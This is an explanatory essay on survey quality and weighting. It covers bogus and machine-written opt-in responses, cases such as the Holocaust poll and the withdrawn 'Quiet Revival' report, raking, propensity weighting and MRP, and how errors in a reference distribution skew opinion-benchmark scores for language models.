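In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans who do rounds to 0%, so practically every "yes" was false. Yet 12% of respondents who gave an age under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic and 2% of those who did not. These are minimum estimates of how many people answered falsely or carelessly, because a bogus respondent who clicked "no" looks the same as an honest one.

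### Why rare attitudes are inflated most

Suppose a share b of the sample is bogus, and a is the percentage of bogus respondents who say "yes" to some question. If p is the percentage of genuine respondents who say "yes", the survey finds

(1 − b) · p + b · a

and the error is b · (a − p). As with people who are offline, the error is the size of the group times its difference from everyone else.

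If 5% of respondents say "yes" to everything, a survey will record 5.95% of respondents (0.95 × 1% + 5%) as holding an attitude that only 1% of people hold. That is about six times the true rate, and 84% of the people recorded as holding the attitude are those who say "yes" to everything. The table compares this with a survey in which 5% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random.

| True share of "yes" | 5% say "yes" to everything | 5% answer at random |
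|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

Both habits inflate rare attitudes but distort results little when opinion is evenly split. This may be why opt-in polls can be accurate on elections and still be badly wrong about fringe beliefs. Pew Research Center cites studies in which bogus respondents led opt-in surveys to overestimate support for political violence and the number of people who had swallowed bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19.

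The error grows when bogus respondents concentrate in one group. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people has 950 genuine respondents, including 190 under 30, and 50 bogus ones, including 30 who claim to be under 30. Bogus respondents are then 5% of the sample but 14% of the young group. If they say "yes" to everything, an attitude that 1% of every age group holds will appear at 14.5% among the young and 3.5% among everyone else. A benchmark that tests whether a model can predict differences between age groups would include this false gap as a real difference.

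### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Sides (2024) recounts in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that YouGov conducted the poll for *The Economist*. The result spread widely in the news and on social media.

In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its American Trends Panel the same question, with the same wording and format. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. Pew also repeated a question on abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of adults under 30 had said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. In three other random-sample polls from 2023, which asked somewhat different questions, 26% to 28% of young adults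 opposed legal abortion.

Pew says these gaps are what a large number of bogus respondents would produce. If the genuine respondents under 30 held the views that Pew found, and every bogus respondent agreed with the Holocaust statement, about 18% of the age group would have to be bogus, which is not far above the 12% who claimed to have a submarine licence. To explain the abortion result as well, at least 32% would have to be bogus, even if every one of them chose a restrictive answer. Either about a third of the "young adults" were bogus, or something else contributed, such as chance variation in a small group or genuine volunteers with unusually conservative views.

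Pew's 3% is also an inexact measure of Holocaust denial. Pew would not have chosen this wording, because "myth" is ambiguous and some people agree with any statement they find confusing. But both surveys used it, so the wording can't explain why their results differ.

Sides, a political scientist who uses YouGov's data in his research, objects to the conclusion that all opt-in polls are worthless. He points out that YouGov is among the better opt-in pollsters. He advises caution about results that depend on a small group and a controversial subject. By that rule, a poll's national distribution for an evenly split question could be sound even if its distribution for young adults on a fringe belief is mostly noise.

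### The "Quiet Revival"

The Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published the report *The Quiet Revival* in April 2025. The charity said that the share of adults in England and Wales who were Christians and went to church at least once a month had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, based on two YouGov surveys. According to Religion News Service, the reported share among people aged 18 to 24 rose from 4% to 16%.

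A margin of error covers only sampling error, so it would be just as small if a tenth of the respondents were fraudulent. The Bible Society nevertheless called both samples "highly reliable" because they had a 1% margin of error, according to Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data*.

The British Social Attitudes survey, which draws addresses at random, found no such rise. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* reports that, in the survey's results for Great Britain, monthly churchgoing Christians fell from 12% of adults in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% of those aged 18 to 34.

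Part of this fall could come from a change of method. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026), the survey switched in 2020 from interviews in people's homes to online questionnaires with a phone option, and people may claim to attend church more often when they are talking to an interviewer. Results since the switch don't have this problem, and they show no revival among the young. The share of adults under 35 who attended a Christian service every week stayed between 3% and 5% from 2021 to 2025, and was 4% in the latest survey. NatCen adds that some congregations may look younger because they have lost older members. Weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over fell from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025.

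YouGov, which ran the Bible Society's survey, had asked the same question a few months earlier for the British Election Study. Humanists UK reports that 6.6% of the 30,000 people in that earlier survey were monthly churchgoing Christians, just over half the Bible Society's figure.

The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 data. YouGov says the fraud was more common than in its other polls at the time, and changed the main result by "a few points". It gives two reasons:

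- YouGov did not properly apply some of the anti-fraud tools it had in 2024. The Bible Society's chief executive, in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, says these tools screen out people who live outside the survey area, answer at random or complete the survey several times.
- The survey set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, to get enough young people from each ethnic group. These are the groups that fraudsters are most likely to claim membership of.

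A fairly small share of fraudulent answers could produce these figures. If the true share was 9% and every fraudulent respondent claimed to attend monthly, about 3% of the sample would have to be fraudulent to produce 12%. Among those aged 18 to 24, about 11% would be enough to raise 6% to 16%. Nobody can check these guesses, because YouGov cannot apply all of its newer tools to old data and says the full effect is unknown.

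Clicking at random would have a similar effect, though more people would have to do it. The British Social Attitudes question on attendance has eight substantive answers, three of which mean monthly or more often. Someone who picks one of the eight at random has a 37.5% chance of looking like a regular churchgoer. If the Bible Society's survey used a similar scale, its fraudulent respondents could have inflated the churchgoing figure by answering at random.

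YouGov's first check, when the report began to attract attention, found nothing wrong. Other surveys seemed to support the report. In YouGov's own polling, belief in God among British adults aged 18 to 24 rose from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025, and surveys commissioned by several Christian organisations had similar findings. But Pew Research Center points out that these surveys were all opt-in. If they attract the same kinds of bogus respondents, their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right. In the much larger Labour Force Survey, which uses a random sample, the share of people aged 18 to 34 who called themselves Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

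The Bible Society still believes that something has changed, citing rising Bible sales and adult conversions. It says in Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* that the error means only that this survey cannot support the findings. That is correct, but the random-sample surveys give separate reasons to doubt a rise in churchgoing. YouGov promised to repeat the survey by early summer 2026, and the chief executive told Psephizo to expect a new report "probably in October". Neither organisation appears to have published the results by early December.

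### How common are machine-written answers?

The political scientist Sean Westwood warned in 2025 that automated respondents built on language models can pass as people in online surveys (abstract in District of Columbia Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). The evidence so far suggests that how often this happens depends heavily on the platform.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood and others of treating three different activities as one. A person may use a chatbot to help write an answer, usually to an open-ended question. A program may complete a whole survey after someone gives it the link. Programs may also hold panel accounts and take part month after month with no human involved. They say Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey it has been given. To do lasting damage, it would also have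 to maintain a believable account history on a platform that monitors its members, and nobody in this debate had tested that. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking his results.

The journal that published Westwood's article rejected this reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, the paid research platform, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still useful for judging benchmarks. A reference distribution comes from multiple-choice answers, so a program that picks the options distorts it, but a chatbot that tidies up someone's written comments does not.

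A 2026 study that Prolific funded and helped to write looked for programs that answer surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed to come from a machine. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Even those may not have come from chatbots, because the suspicious answers were careless and inconsistent, like those of the simple scripts that people have used to fill in online surveys for decades, whereas the chatbots that the team tested did better than people on nearly all measures of quality.

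The result depends on Prolific's detection tool. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the fewer than 1% flagged at the 12 companies could all be human. The greater worry is that the tool misses AI-completed surveys, because the trial covered only five AI systems that the researchers ran themselves and did not test the tool against someone trying to avoid detection. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, so researchers who accept anyone may see more fraud. Westwood declined to take part, citing Prolific's financial interest and outsiders' inability to test the tool.

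In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) also found a wide gap between platforms. They surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. The share of respondents who seemed to have used a model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk respondents all had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating there is little assurance that people write their own answers.

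The 80% refers to people who had help with a written answer and the 16% to surveys that a machine may have completed, so the two figures are compatible. Xu and Malkin's estimates are also rough, because they had about 50 people in each group and no way to confirm who had used a model.

Researchers in Prolific's study found no one using an AI agent that operates a web browser, but these agents were not yet widely available. When the researchers tried some themselves, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Such agents are now common, so the mid-2025 finding is a weak guide to the present. Andrew Gordon, who led the study, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting the situation a couple of months ahead. For now he considers careless and dishonest people the bigger problem. Natalia Pinzón, a University of California,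 Davis researcher not involved in the study, agrees.

### Scoring a model against a model's answers

When a language model fills in a survey, its answers raise the benchmark scores of other models that share its opinions. Human respondents who say yes regardless of the question, even when asked whether they operate a submarine, instead slightly lower the score of every sensible model.

Suppose 40% of people favour a policy, and the language models that some respondents use to complete surveys answer "yes" 70% of the time. If these models write 10% of the answers, the reference distribution shows 43% in favour. A model that predicts the correct 40% scores 0.97. One that predicts 44%, because it leans slightly towards the machine-written answers, scores 0.99 and ranks higher despite being wrong.

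In general, if machines write a share b of the answers, a model that gives exactly the machines' answers has its measured error reduced by that share. In this example, the model is 30 points from real opinion but 27 from the reference distribution. A model that predicts people perfectly is 3 points from the reference distribution. The same rule holds for the Wasserstein distance on longer ordered scales, because the running totals mix in the same proportions. If machines wrote half the answers, the two models would tie, and if they wrote more than half, the model that matches the machines would score better.

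Testing a model against machine-written answers is circular, because the survey is supposed to provide evidence about people that does not depend on any model. Training on such a survey makes the problem worse. A developer who trains a model on part of the survey and tests it on the rest will reward it for imitating machine-written answers, and its score will rise as if it had learned more about the public. Comparing random halves of the respondents would not reveal the problem, since both halves contain machine-written answers.

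Errors from machine-written answers probably would not cancel out across questions. Xu and Malkin cite research in which models' answers were less varied and more positive than people's. If that pattern holds, machine-written answers would repeatedly make the public look more positive and more united than it is.

At the rates that Prolific's study reports, machine-written answers have a small effect on results from most sources. If people's and machines' answers differ by 30 points, 1% of machine answers would shift the result by 0.3 points, and 16% would shift it by 4.8. The polls in OpinionQA ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they are very unlikely to contain such answers. Newer surveys are less likely to be in a model's training data, which is a good reason to use them in benchmarks, but newer opt-in surveys are also more likely to include machine-written answers.

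## How far can weighting correct the sample?

Pollsters can adjust for people who never joined a panel by giving each respondent a weight, which sets how much their answers count. Weighting removes some errors completely and leaves others unchanged, as a small hypothetical survey shows.

### A sample with too many graduates

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they agree with a policy. Graduates are 60% of the sample but 40% of the population. In the sample, 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates agree, so the unweighted result is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

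To correct the mix, the pollster divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. Each graduate gets a weight of 40/60, or 2/3, and everyone else gets 60/40, or 1.5. The 600 graduates now count as 400 people and the 400 others as 600. The result falls to 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50, or 58%.

The price is some precision, because a result that leans heavily on 400 people varies more from one sample to the next. The design effect is the factor by which unequal weights increase the variance of an estimate. For n respondents with weights w, a standard approximation is

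design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,167, so the design effect is about 1.17. Dividing the sample of 1,000 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 857. The margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.3 points, which is worth accepting if the weights have removed 4 points of error.

Weighting corrects the sample if the non-graduates who answered think like the non-graduates who didn't. If true agreement among non-graduates is 42% instead of the 50% found in the sample, true support is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 42, or 53.2%, and the weighted result is 4.8 points too high. The weighted sample has the right proportion of non-graduates, but too many of them agree, because a non-graduate who agrees was 38% more likely to end up in the sample than one who disagrees.

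Weighting on education cannot fix this bias, because every non-graduate gets the same weight whatever their opinion. The pollster could reach 53.2% only by weighting the sample as if 16% of adults were graduates, which no data would support. The effective sample size of 857 does not reflect the bias, because the design effect covers only random variation. With the 4.8 points of bias included, the estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 96 people.

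Weighting assumes that, within each weighted group, whether people answer is unrelated to their opinion, but that assumption fails here. Statisticians call it ignorability because, when it holds, they can ignore how people came to be in the sample. All the usual adjustment methods rely on this assumption, though they differ in how many characteristics they can handle and in what else they assume.

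### Raking

Suppose volunteering explains why the non-graduates in the sample are unusual. People who do unpaid work for others answer surveys readily, and non-graduates who volunteer are more likely than other non-graduates to agree with the policy.

| | Share of population | Respondents | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who volunteer | 20% | 300 | 70% |
| Graduates who do not | 20% | 300 | 70% |
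| Non-graduates who volunteer | 18% | 200 | 70% |
| Non-graduates who do not | 42% | 200 | 30% |

Raking adjusts for one characteristic at a time:

1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. The pollster matches education, which gives graduates 2/3 and the others 1.5. The estimate is 58%, as before.
3. Volunteers are now 50% of the weighted sample but 38% of the population. The pollster multiplies their weights by 0.76 and everyone else's by 1.24.
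4. If this has disturbed the education mix, the pollster repeats both adjustments until education and volunteering match together. In this example they already do.

The estimate is now 55.1%, closer to the true 53.2% but still 1.9 points too high. The weighted sample has the correct overall shares of graduates and volunteers, but it has too many non-graduates who volunteer. They make up 22.8% of the weighted sample and 18% of the population.

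Raking is easy to use because it needs only the population total for each characteristic, but it keeps the sample's pattern of which characteristics go together. It would have given the right answer in the example if volunteering had raised everyone's chance of answering by the same factor, whatever their education, or had changed everyone's opinion by the same number of points.

A pollster who knew the population share of all four combinations could weight to those shares directly and get exactly 53.2%, but would need a source that measured both characteristics in the same people. Adding age, race, region and party also creates thousands of combinations, most with no respondents.

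### Propensity weighting

In a random sample, someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection stands for 1,000 people. Propensity weighting applies the same idea to volunteers, whose chance of taking part the researcher has to estimate. Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, set out a version that uses a reference sample, a better survey whose respondents answered the same background questions:

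1. The researcher weights the reference sample so that it represents the population. It need not contain the opinion question.
2. Comparing the volunteers with the reference sample, the researcher estimates the probability that a person with characteristics x takes part. The model is π(x) = exp(x′θ) / (1 + exp(x′θ)), where θ holds a coefficient for each characteristic.
3. Each volunteer gets a weight of 1/π(x).
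4. The estimate is the weighted average of the volunteers' answers.

In a population of 1 million with 400,000 graduates, the 600 graduates in the invented survey each had a 0.15% chance of taking part, and the 400 others each had a 0.067% chance. Their weights are the inverses of these chances, 667 and 1,500. These are in the same ratio as 2/3 and 1.5, so the estimate is again 58%.

The method handles many characteristics more flexibly than raking, but it also assumes more. The model must have the right form, the reference sample must be sound, and every kind of person must have some chance of taking part. People without internet access have no chance of joining most opt-in samples. People with a very small chance of taking part get very large weights, which can make the estimate unstable.

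Sen and Lahiri applied the method to the three opt-in samples from Pew's 2021 comparison, using the three probability-based panels as reference samples. On 12 yes/no questions, the average errors were 9.1, 9.2 and 6.5 points. With Pew's own weights, made by a form of raking, they were 8.7, 8.4 and 6.1 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting method, because the propensity model used only age, gender, race, education and region, while Pew's weights also covered characteristics such as party and religion.

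### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Weighting changes how much each respondent counts. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) instead predicts the opinion of every kind of person in the population and adds up the predictions:

1. The researcher divides the population into cells, one for each combination of characteristics. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, use 117,844 cells that combine state, gender, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote.
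2. A statistical model relates the survey answers to these characteristics. "Multilevel" means that it pulls estimates for small groups towards those for the whole sample or for similar groups. If the only three respondents from Wyoming all agree, the model does not put agreement in Wyoming at 100%.
3. The model predicts the share who agree in every cell, including cells with no respondents.
4. The researcher averages the predictions, counting each cell by the number of people in it. With p for the predicted share in a cell and N for its population, the estimate is Σ(N × p) / ΣN.

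With two cells, graduates and others, the estimate is again 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50, or 58%. MRP assumes that respondents in a cell hold the same opinions as other people in it, and that the model pools similar groups sensibly. It also requires the size of every cell. Researchers have used it successfully on very unusual samples. Cerina and Duch cite a sample of Xbox players that earlier researchers used to forecast state results in the 2012 US presidential election.

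MRP is less convenient for a benchmark. It needs a separate model for each question, so OpinionQA would require 1,498 of them. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights that other researchers can apply to the same respondents.

### Doubly robust estimation

Propensity weighting relies on a model of who answers, and MRP on a model of what they answer. Doubly robust estimation uses both kinds of model, so that one can make up for a mistake in the other:

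1. The researcher fits a model that predicts each person's answer from their characteristics, and averages its predictions over the population or a weighted reference sample.
2. For each respondent, the researcher subtracts the prediction from the real answer.
3. The weighted average of these differences, using propensity weights, shows how far off the predictions are. The researcher adds it to the average prediction.

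In symbols, with y for the real answer and m(x) for the predicted one,

estimate = population average of m(x) + weighted average of (y − m(x))

The table applies this to the example, with mistakes made on purpose.

| Predicted agreement | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of graduates, 50% of others | All equal (wrong) | 58% | 0 | 58% |
| 60% of everyone (wrong) | 2/3 and 1.5 | 60% | −2 | 58% |
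| 60% of everyone (wrong) | All equal (wrong) | 60% | +2 | 62% |

Either model alone is enough to reach 58%. No combination gives 53.2%, because both models' information about non-graduates comes from the same unusual respondents. The method protects against a badly specified model, but it cannot correct for a characteristic that the researcher did not measure.

### What Pew adjusts for, and why

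The choice of characteristics is therefore crucial. Pew Research Center adjusts the weights of its American Trends Panel (ATP) to match population figures twice, first for the whole panel and then for the people who complete each survey. The table lists the characteristics it used in August 2026.

| Characteristic | Source of the population figure | Reason for adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, in pairs; region by metropolitan status; country of birth and years in the US | Census Bureau's American Community Survey, 2024 | Some groups, such as young adults and people without a degree, answer less often |
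| Volunteering | Census Bureau's volunteering survey, 2023 | The panel has too many civically engaged people |
| Frequency of internet use | Pew's reference survey, 2025 | People who do not use the internet answer less often |
| Religious affiliation | Pew's reference survey, 2025 | Part of the changes after Pew's 2016 accuracy study |
| Party, by race or ethnicity and by age | Pew's reference survey, 2026 | Panel recruits had become less Republican |
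| Turnout and vote in 2024 | Official results and turnout estimates | Polls that adjusted for party still understated support for Trump |

Mercer and Lau list religion and volunteering among the adjustments Pew added after 2016, but give no separate reason for religion. One plausible reason is that religion is related to many attitudes that education and age do not capture. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reports that, after demographic weighting, its opt-in sample still differed from Pew's reference survey on two of the other characteristics, volunteering and party.

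Pew Research Center has adjusted for party affiliation since 2014. A trustworthy target was hard to find, because no federal survey regularly publishes party figures and the General Social Survey leaves out noncitizens. In 2020 Pew therefore started its own annual reference survey, which people can answer on paper. The first edition had a response rate of 29% and more than 4,000 respondents, most of whom answered by mail.

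A 29% response rate is much higher than the ATP's 3%, but it still leaves most people out, and any error in the reference survey carries over into the panel's weights. If the reference survey put the Republican share 2 points too low and the Democratic share 2 points too high, and the parties differed by 50 points on some issue, the ATP's result on that issue would be off by 1 point.

Pew Research Center added past vote to its weighting in June 2025 because many people vote against their own party and may think differently from those who don't. By then states had finished updating their voting records, so Pew could check which panelists had voted. The change had little effect on the results. Pew compared 184 estimates with and without it, and 182 differed by one percentage point or less. Support for suspending asylum applications, for example, rose from 38% to 39%.

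Weighting on turnout removes the excess of voters that remained in 2021 after weighting on registration, but researchers can then no longer use turnout to test the panel. The polls in OpinionQA ended before Pew began weighting on turnout, so their published weights do not adjust for it.

All these adjustments make the panel's estimates somewhat less precise. The August 2026 survey had 5,166 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, compared with about 1.4 for a simple random sample of that size. This implies a design effect of roughly 1.4 and an effective sample size of about 3,750. Part of the loss comes from oversampling Asian adults. Pew limits the loss by capping the largest and smallest 1% of weights, though the sample may then match its targets slightly less well.

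### How much error weighting removed from opt-in samples

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) is the most thorough test of these choices, and it used opt-in samples, where the weights have more to correct. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy analysed more than 30,000 interviews that three companies conducted for Pew in 2016. They drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people from each company's data 1,000 times and compared the weighted results with official figures on 24 questions.

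In "For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?" (2018), Pew Research Center tested raking, propensity weighting and matching, alone and in combination, but not multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). It ran every method with two sets of variables. One contained only demographics (age, sex, education, race and region). The other added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people identified as evangelical Christians.

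| Adjustment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 points |
| Best method, with both sets of variables | 6.0 points |

Even the best procedure left about 70% of the original error. Adding the political variables to demographics reduced the error by another 1.4 points, while the more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. In 2021, Pew's three opt-in samples still had an average error of 5.8 points after weighting on variables that included volunteering, religion and internet use.

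Raking 8,000 interviews instead of 2,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 points, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points. Raking on the extra variables never raised the average margin of error by more than 0.2 points.

The results behind this average vary widely by topic. On three questions about political engagement, the samples were off by 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights removed 2.9 of those points, and adding political variables removed another 8.8, presumably because it gave registered voters less weight. Even after this weighting, the samples overstated 2014 turnout by 17 points, although some respondents may have falsely claimed to have voted.

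Weighting made the results on personal finances worse. The samples had too many people with postgraduate degrees, but also too many with low incomes. Correcting for education gave more weight to people with less education, who tend to earn less, so the weighted samples became even poorer. Adjusting for voter registration made them poorer still, because registered voters tend to be better off. A weight that corrects one characteristic can therefore increase the error on a related one.

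For opinions there were no official figures, but Mercer and colleagues measured how far the political variables moved the results:

- Support for Barack Obama's health care law fell from 51% to 46%, and approval of Obama fell from 56% to 52%.
- The share who saw a lot of discrimination against Black people fell from 58% to 55%.
- The share who said immigrants strengthen the country fell from 51% to 50%.
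- The share who said the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72%.

The first of these shifts brought the results closer to those of random-sample polls. The shifts also show that two benchmark builders could weight the same respondents in two defensible ways and get reference distributions 5 points apart on a partisan question.

The blog post *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018) objects to the conclusion that complex methods make little difference, arguing that their advantage is letting researchers adjust for more variables. This is compatible with Pew's results, because Pew gave every method the same short list of variables, which raking could handle. With dozens of variables and small groups, MRP might do noticeably better, if the variables are related both to whether people answer the survey and to their opinions.

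### When the opinion itself affects who answers

Sometimes no list of background variables is enough to correct the sample, because people take part because of the opinion the survey measures. Cerina and Duch study social media, where conservatives may avoid a platform they regard as liberal. Two people with the same age, education and past vote can then have different chances of being in the sample, and ordinary MRP gives a biased result.

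The correction uses the odds of agreeing, which are the share who agree divided by the share who do not. Among non-graduates in the invented survey, the sample's odds are 50/50, or 1, while the true odds are 42/58, or about 0.72. Dividing the sample's odds by 1.38 gives the true odds, which correspond to 42% agreeing.

The researcher has to know the 42% in advance, so the adjustment is useful mainly for estimating opinion in smaller groups. If 60% of the non-graduates sampled in one state agree, their odds of agreeing are 1.5. Dividing by 1.38 gives 1.09, which corresponds to 52%. This assumes that people who agree are overrepresented by the same factor in every state. Cerina and Duch add the adjustment to the MRP model as a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of being sampled for people who agree and people who don't. They leave it out when predicting the population's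 answers.

In tests on 150 simulated populations of a million people, ordinary MRP had an average bias 9.3 points larger than with random samples. The correction reduced this excess to 1.5 points.

Results from the 2020 US presidential election were less clear. Cerina and Duch collected Twitter users who had mentioned Biden or Trump, and used GPT-3.5 to infer each person's background and vote from their profile and tweets. They took the national vote shares from polling averages. With up to ten tweets per person, the corrected estimates still overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 5 points across states. With fewer tweets, or with human workers in place of the model, the error was 9 points. GPT-3.5's training data also extended past the election, so its guesses about people's votes may have reflected the result.

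After the same correction, a sample of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had no average error on the margin because its errors in different states cancelled out. The typical state estimate was still off by about 9 points.

The main obstacle to using this correction for an opinion benchmark is that it needs an outside figure for the national share. Election pollsters can get one from other polls and, eventually, the result. For most questions about trust, science or gender roles, the national share is what the benchmark builder is trying to find out. If a good national survey had asked the same question, the correction could still help to estimate opinion in each state or age group from a poor sample.

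### Why weights do not remove bogus answers

Selection is only one possible reason why 50% of the non-graduates in the example agree when the true share is 42%. The same gap would appear if the genuine non-graduates in the sample were typical but 55 of the 400 people who ticked "no degree" were bogus respondents who agree with everything. Then 42% of the other 345 would agree, and the rate for all 400 would be 50%.

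Weighting makes this problem worse. The 55 bogus respondents are 5.5% of the sample, but they contribute 8.3% of the weighted result because each is counted as a member of an underrepresented group and given a weight of 1.5. Mercer and Lau point out that the usual adjustments rely on true background answers, so they fail when the same people give false answers about their age or ethnicity and about the subject of the survey.

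After weighting, between 6% and 9% of adults in their three opt-in samples said they had received at least three of four government benefits in 2020, compared with a true share of 0.1%. For these answers to be accurate, the weighted samples would have to overrepresent real recipients of that many benefits by a factor of 60 to 90.

Sen and Lahiri tried correcting the answers themselves. For each question and age group, they measured how far two of Pew's opt-in samples differed from two of its probability-based panels, then subtracted the average difference from the third opt-in sample's results. The largest error for any question and age group fell from 22 points to 9. The method works if false answers follow a similar pattern in different samples, and it needs a random-sample survey that asked the same questions.

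Researchers who already have a probability-based survey may not need the opt-in volunteers, who improved the estimates mainly when the random sample was very small. Combining the corrected opt-in results with all 4,912 usable respondents from the third probability-based panel gave an average error of 2.3 points, against 2.4 for the panel alone. With only 100 people from the panel, adding the opt-in results reduced the error from 8.1 points to 4.7.

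### Why national weights can fail within a group

Weights that make a sample match all adults do not necessarily make its Hispanic or Republican respondents match all Hispanic or Republican adults. Suppose 100 people in the invented survey are Hispanic and 70 of them are graduates, while only 20% of all Hispanic adults are graduates. With weights of 2/3 for graduates and 1.5 for everyone else, graduates make up 51% of the weighted Hispanic group. If 70% of Hispanic graduates and 50% of other Hispanic adults agree, the weighted estimate of agreement among Hispanic adults is 60%, but the true figure is 54%. The national education mix is still correct because the weighted share of graduates among the other respondents is too low.

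Pew prevents this error by weighting on education separately within racial and ethnic groups, but it cannot do the same for every pair of characteristics. The ATP has no weighting target for education among Republicans or for age among Muslims, though OpinionQA has separate reference distributions for both groups. If the share of graduates among the panel's Republicans is 10 points too high, and Republican graduates differ from other Republicans by 20 points on some question, the Republican reference distribution is off by 2 points on that question.

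In Pew's 2018 study, raking with the political variables left an average error of 10.5 points for Hispanic adults. The most elaborate combination of methods reduced it to 9.8, possibly because it corrected imbalances within the group that raking had missed. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the error for Hispanic adults from 10.2 to 9.0 points, but by no more than 0.4 points for any other group.

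Random error is also larger within groups than in the full sample. Pew's August 2026 survey included 252 people born in 2001 or later. The margin of error for this group was 7.5 points, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 170. Adding more weighting targets for a group this small would make its weights more unequal and reduce the effective sample size further.

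## What does a skewed reference do to a model's score?

Any error that remains after weighting enters the reference distribution, which the benchmark treats as correct. Suppose 50% of adults favour a policy, but the weighted panel estimate is 56%. If model A predicts 51% and model B predicts 57%, B gets the better score even though A is closer to the true share.

| | Score against the panel | Score against the population |
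|---|---|---|
| Model A (51%) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Model B (57%) | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The benchmark ranks B first, although A is 6 points closer to public opinion. Whether a real ranking reverses like this depends on the size of the panel's error and on whether the models make similar errors.

### The most that a score can move

The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Let T be the true distribution in the population, R the reference distribution and M the model's prediction. If e is the normalised distance between R and T, then

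W(M, R) ≤ W(M, T) + e

W(M, T) ≤ W(M, R) + e

The measured distance therefore differs from the true distance by at most e, and so does the measured score from the true score. The gap between two models' scores can change by at most 2e, which happens when their scores move by e in opposite directions. In the example, e is 0.06, so the gap can change by at most 0.12. It changes by 0.10, because Model A leads by 0.06 when scored against the population and trails by 0.04 when scored against the panel.

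A model with a measured lead of more than 2e is therefore truly ahead, but one with a smaller lead may not be. On a yes/no question, the ranking reverses exactly when the midpoint between the two predictions lies between the true figure and the panel's. The midpoint between A and B is 54%, which lies between the true 50% and the panel's 56%. Two models that predict 40% and 45% would keep their order, because both scores fall by 0.06. Rankings of poor models can also reverse. For example, models that predict 40% and 70% would swap places, because their midpoint is 55%.

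### What averaging removes

A benchmark score is an average over hundreds of questions. The same limits apply to this average, with e now meaning the average error of the reference distributions, but the score usually moves much less than the limits allow. When the panel's figure is too high, the error improves the score of a model that also predicts too high and worsens the score of one that predicts too low. Suppose the panel is off by 3 points on each of 500 yes/no questions, the model's own errors are larger, and the two sets of errors are independent. The gains and losses then nearly cancel, and the average typically changes by only 3/√500, or about 0.13 points.

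They don't cancel if the model and the panel tend to err in the same direction. For yes/no questions, let m be the typical size of the model's errors and r the typical size of the panel's, both as root mean squares. Let ρ measure how closely the errors agree, from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always proportional). The model's typical measured error is then

√(m² + r² − 2ρmr)

With a true model error of 10 points and a panel error of 3, this gives:

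| Agreement between the errors (ρ) | Measured error |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11.8 points |
| 0 | 10.4 points |
| 0.5 | 8.9 points |

Panel errors that are unrelated to the models' errors make every model look slightly worse and leave the ranking mostly intact, but shared errors can change the ranking. A model with a true error of 9.5 points and no shared skew would have a measured error of 10.0 and rank below the model in the last row, whose true error is 10. A model's measured error is lower than its true error whenever ρ is greater than r/(2m), which is only 0.15 here.

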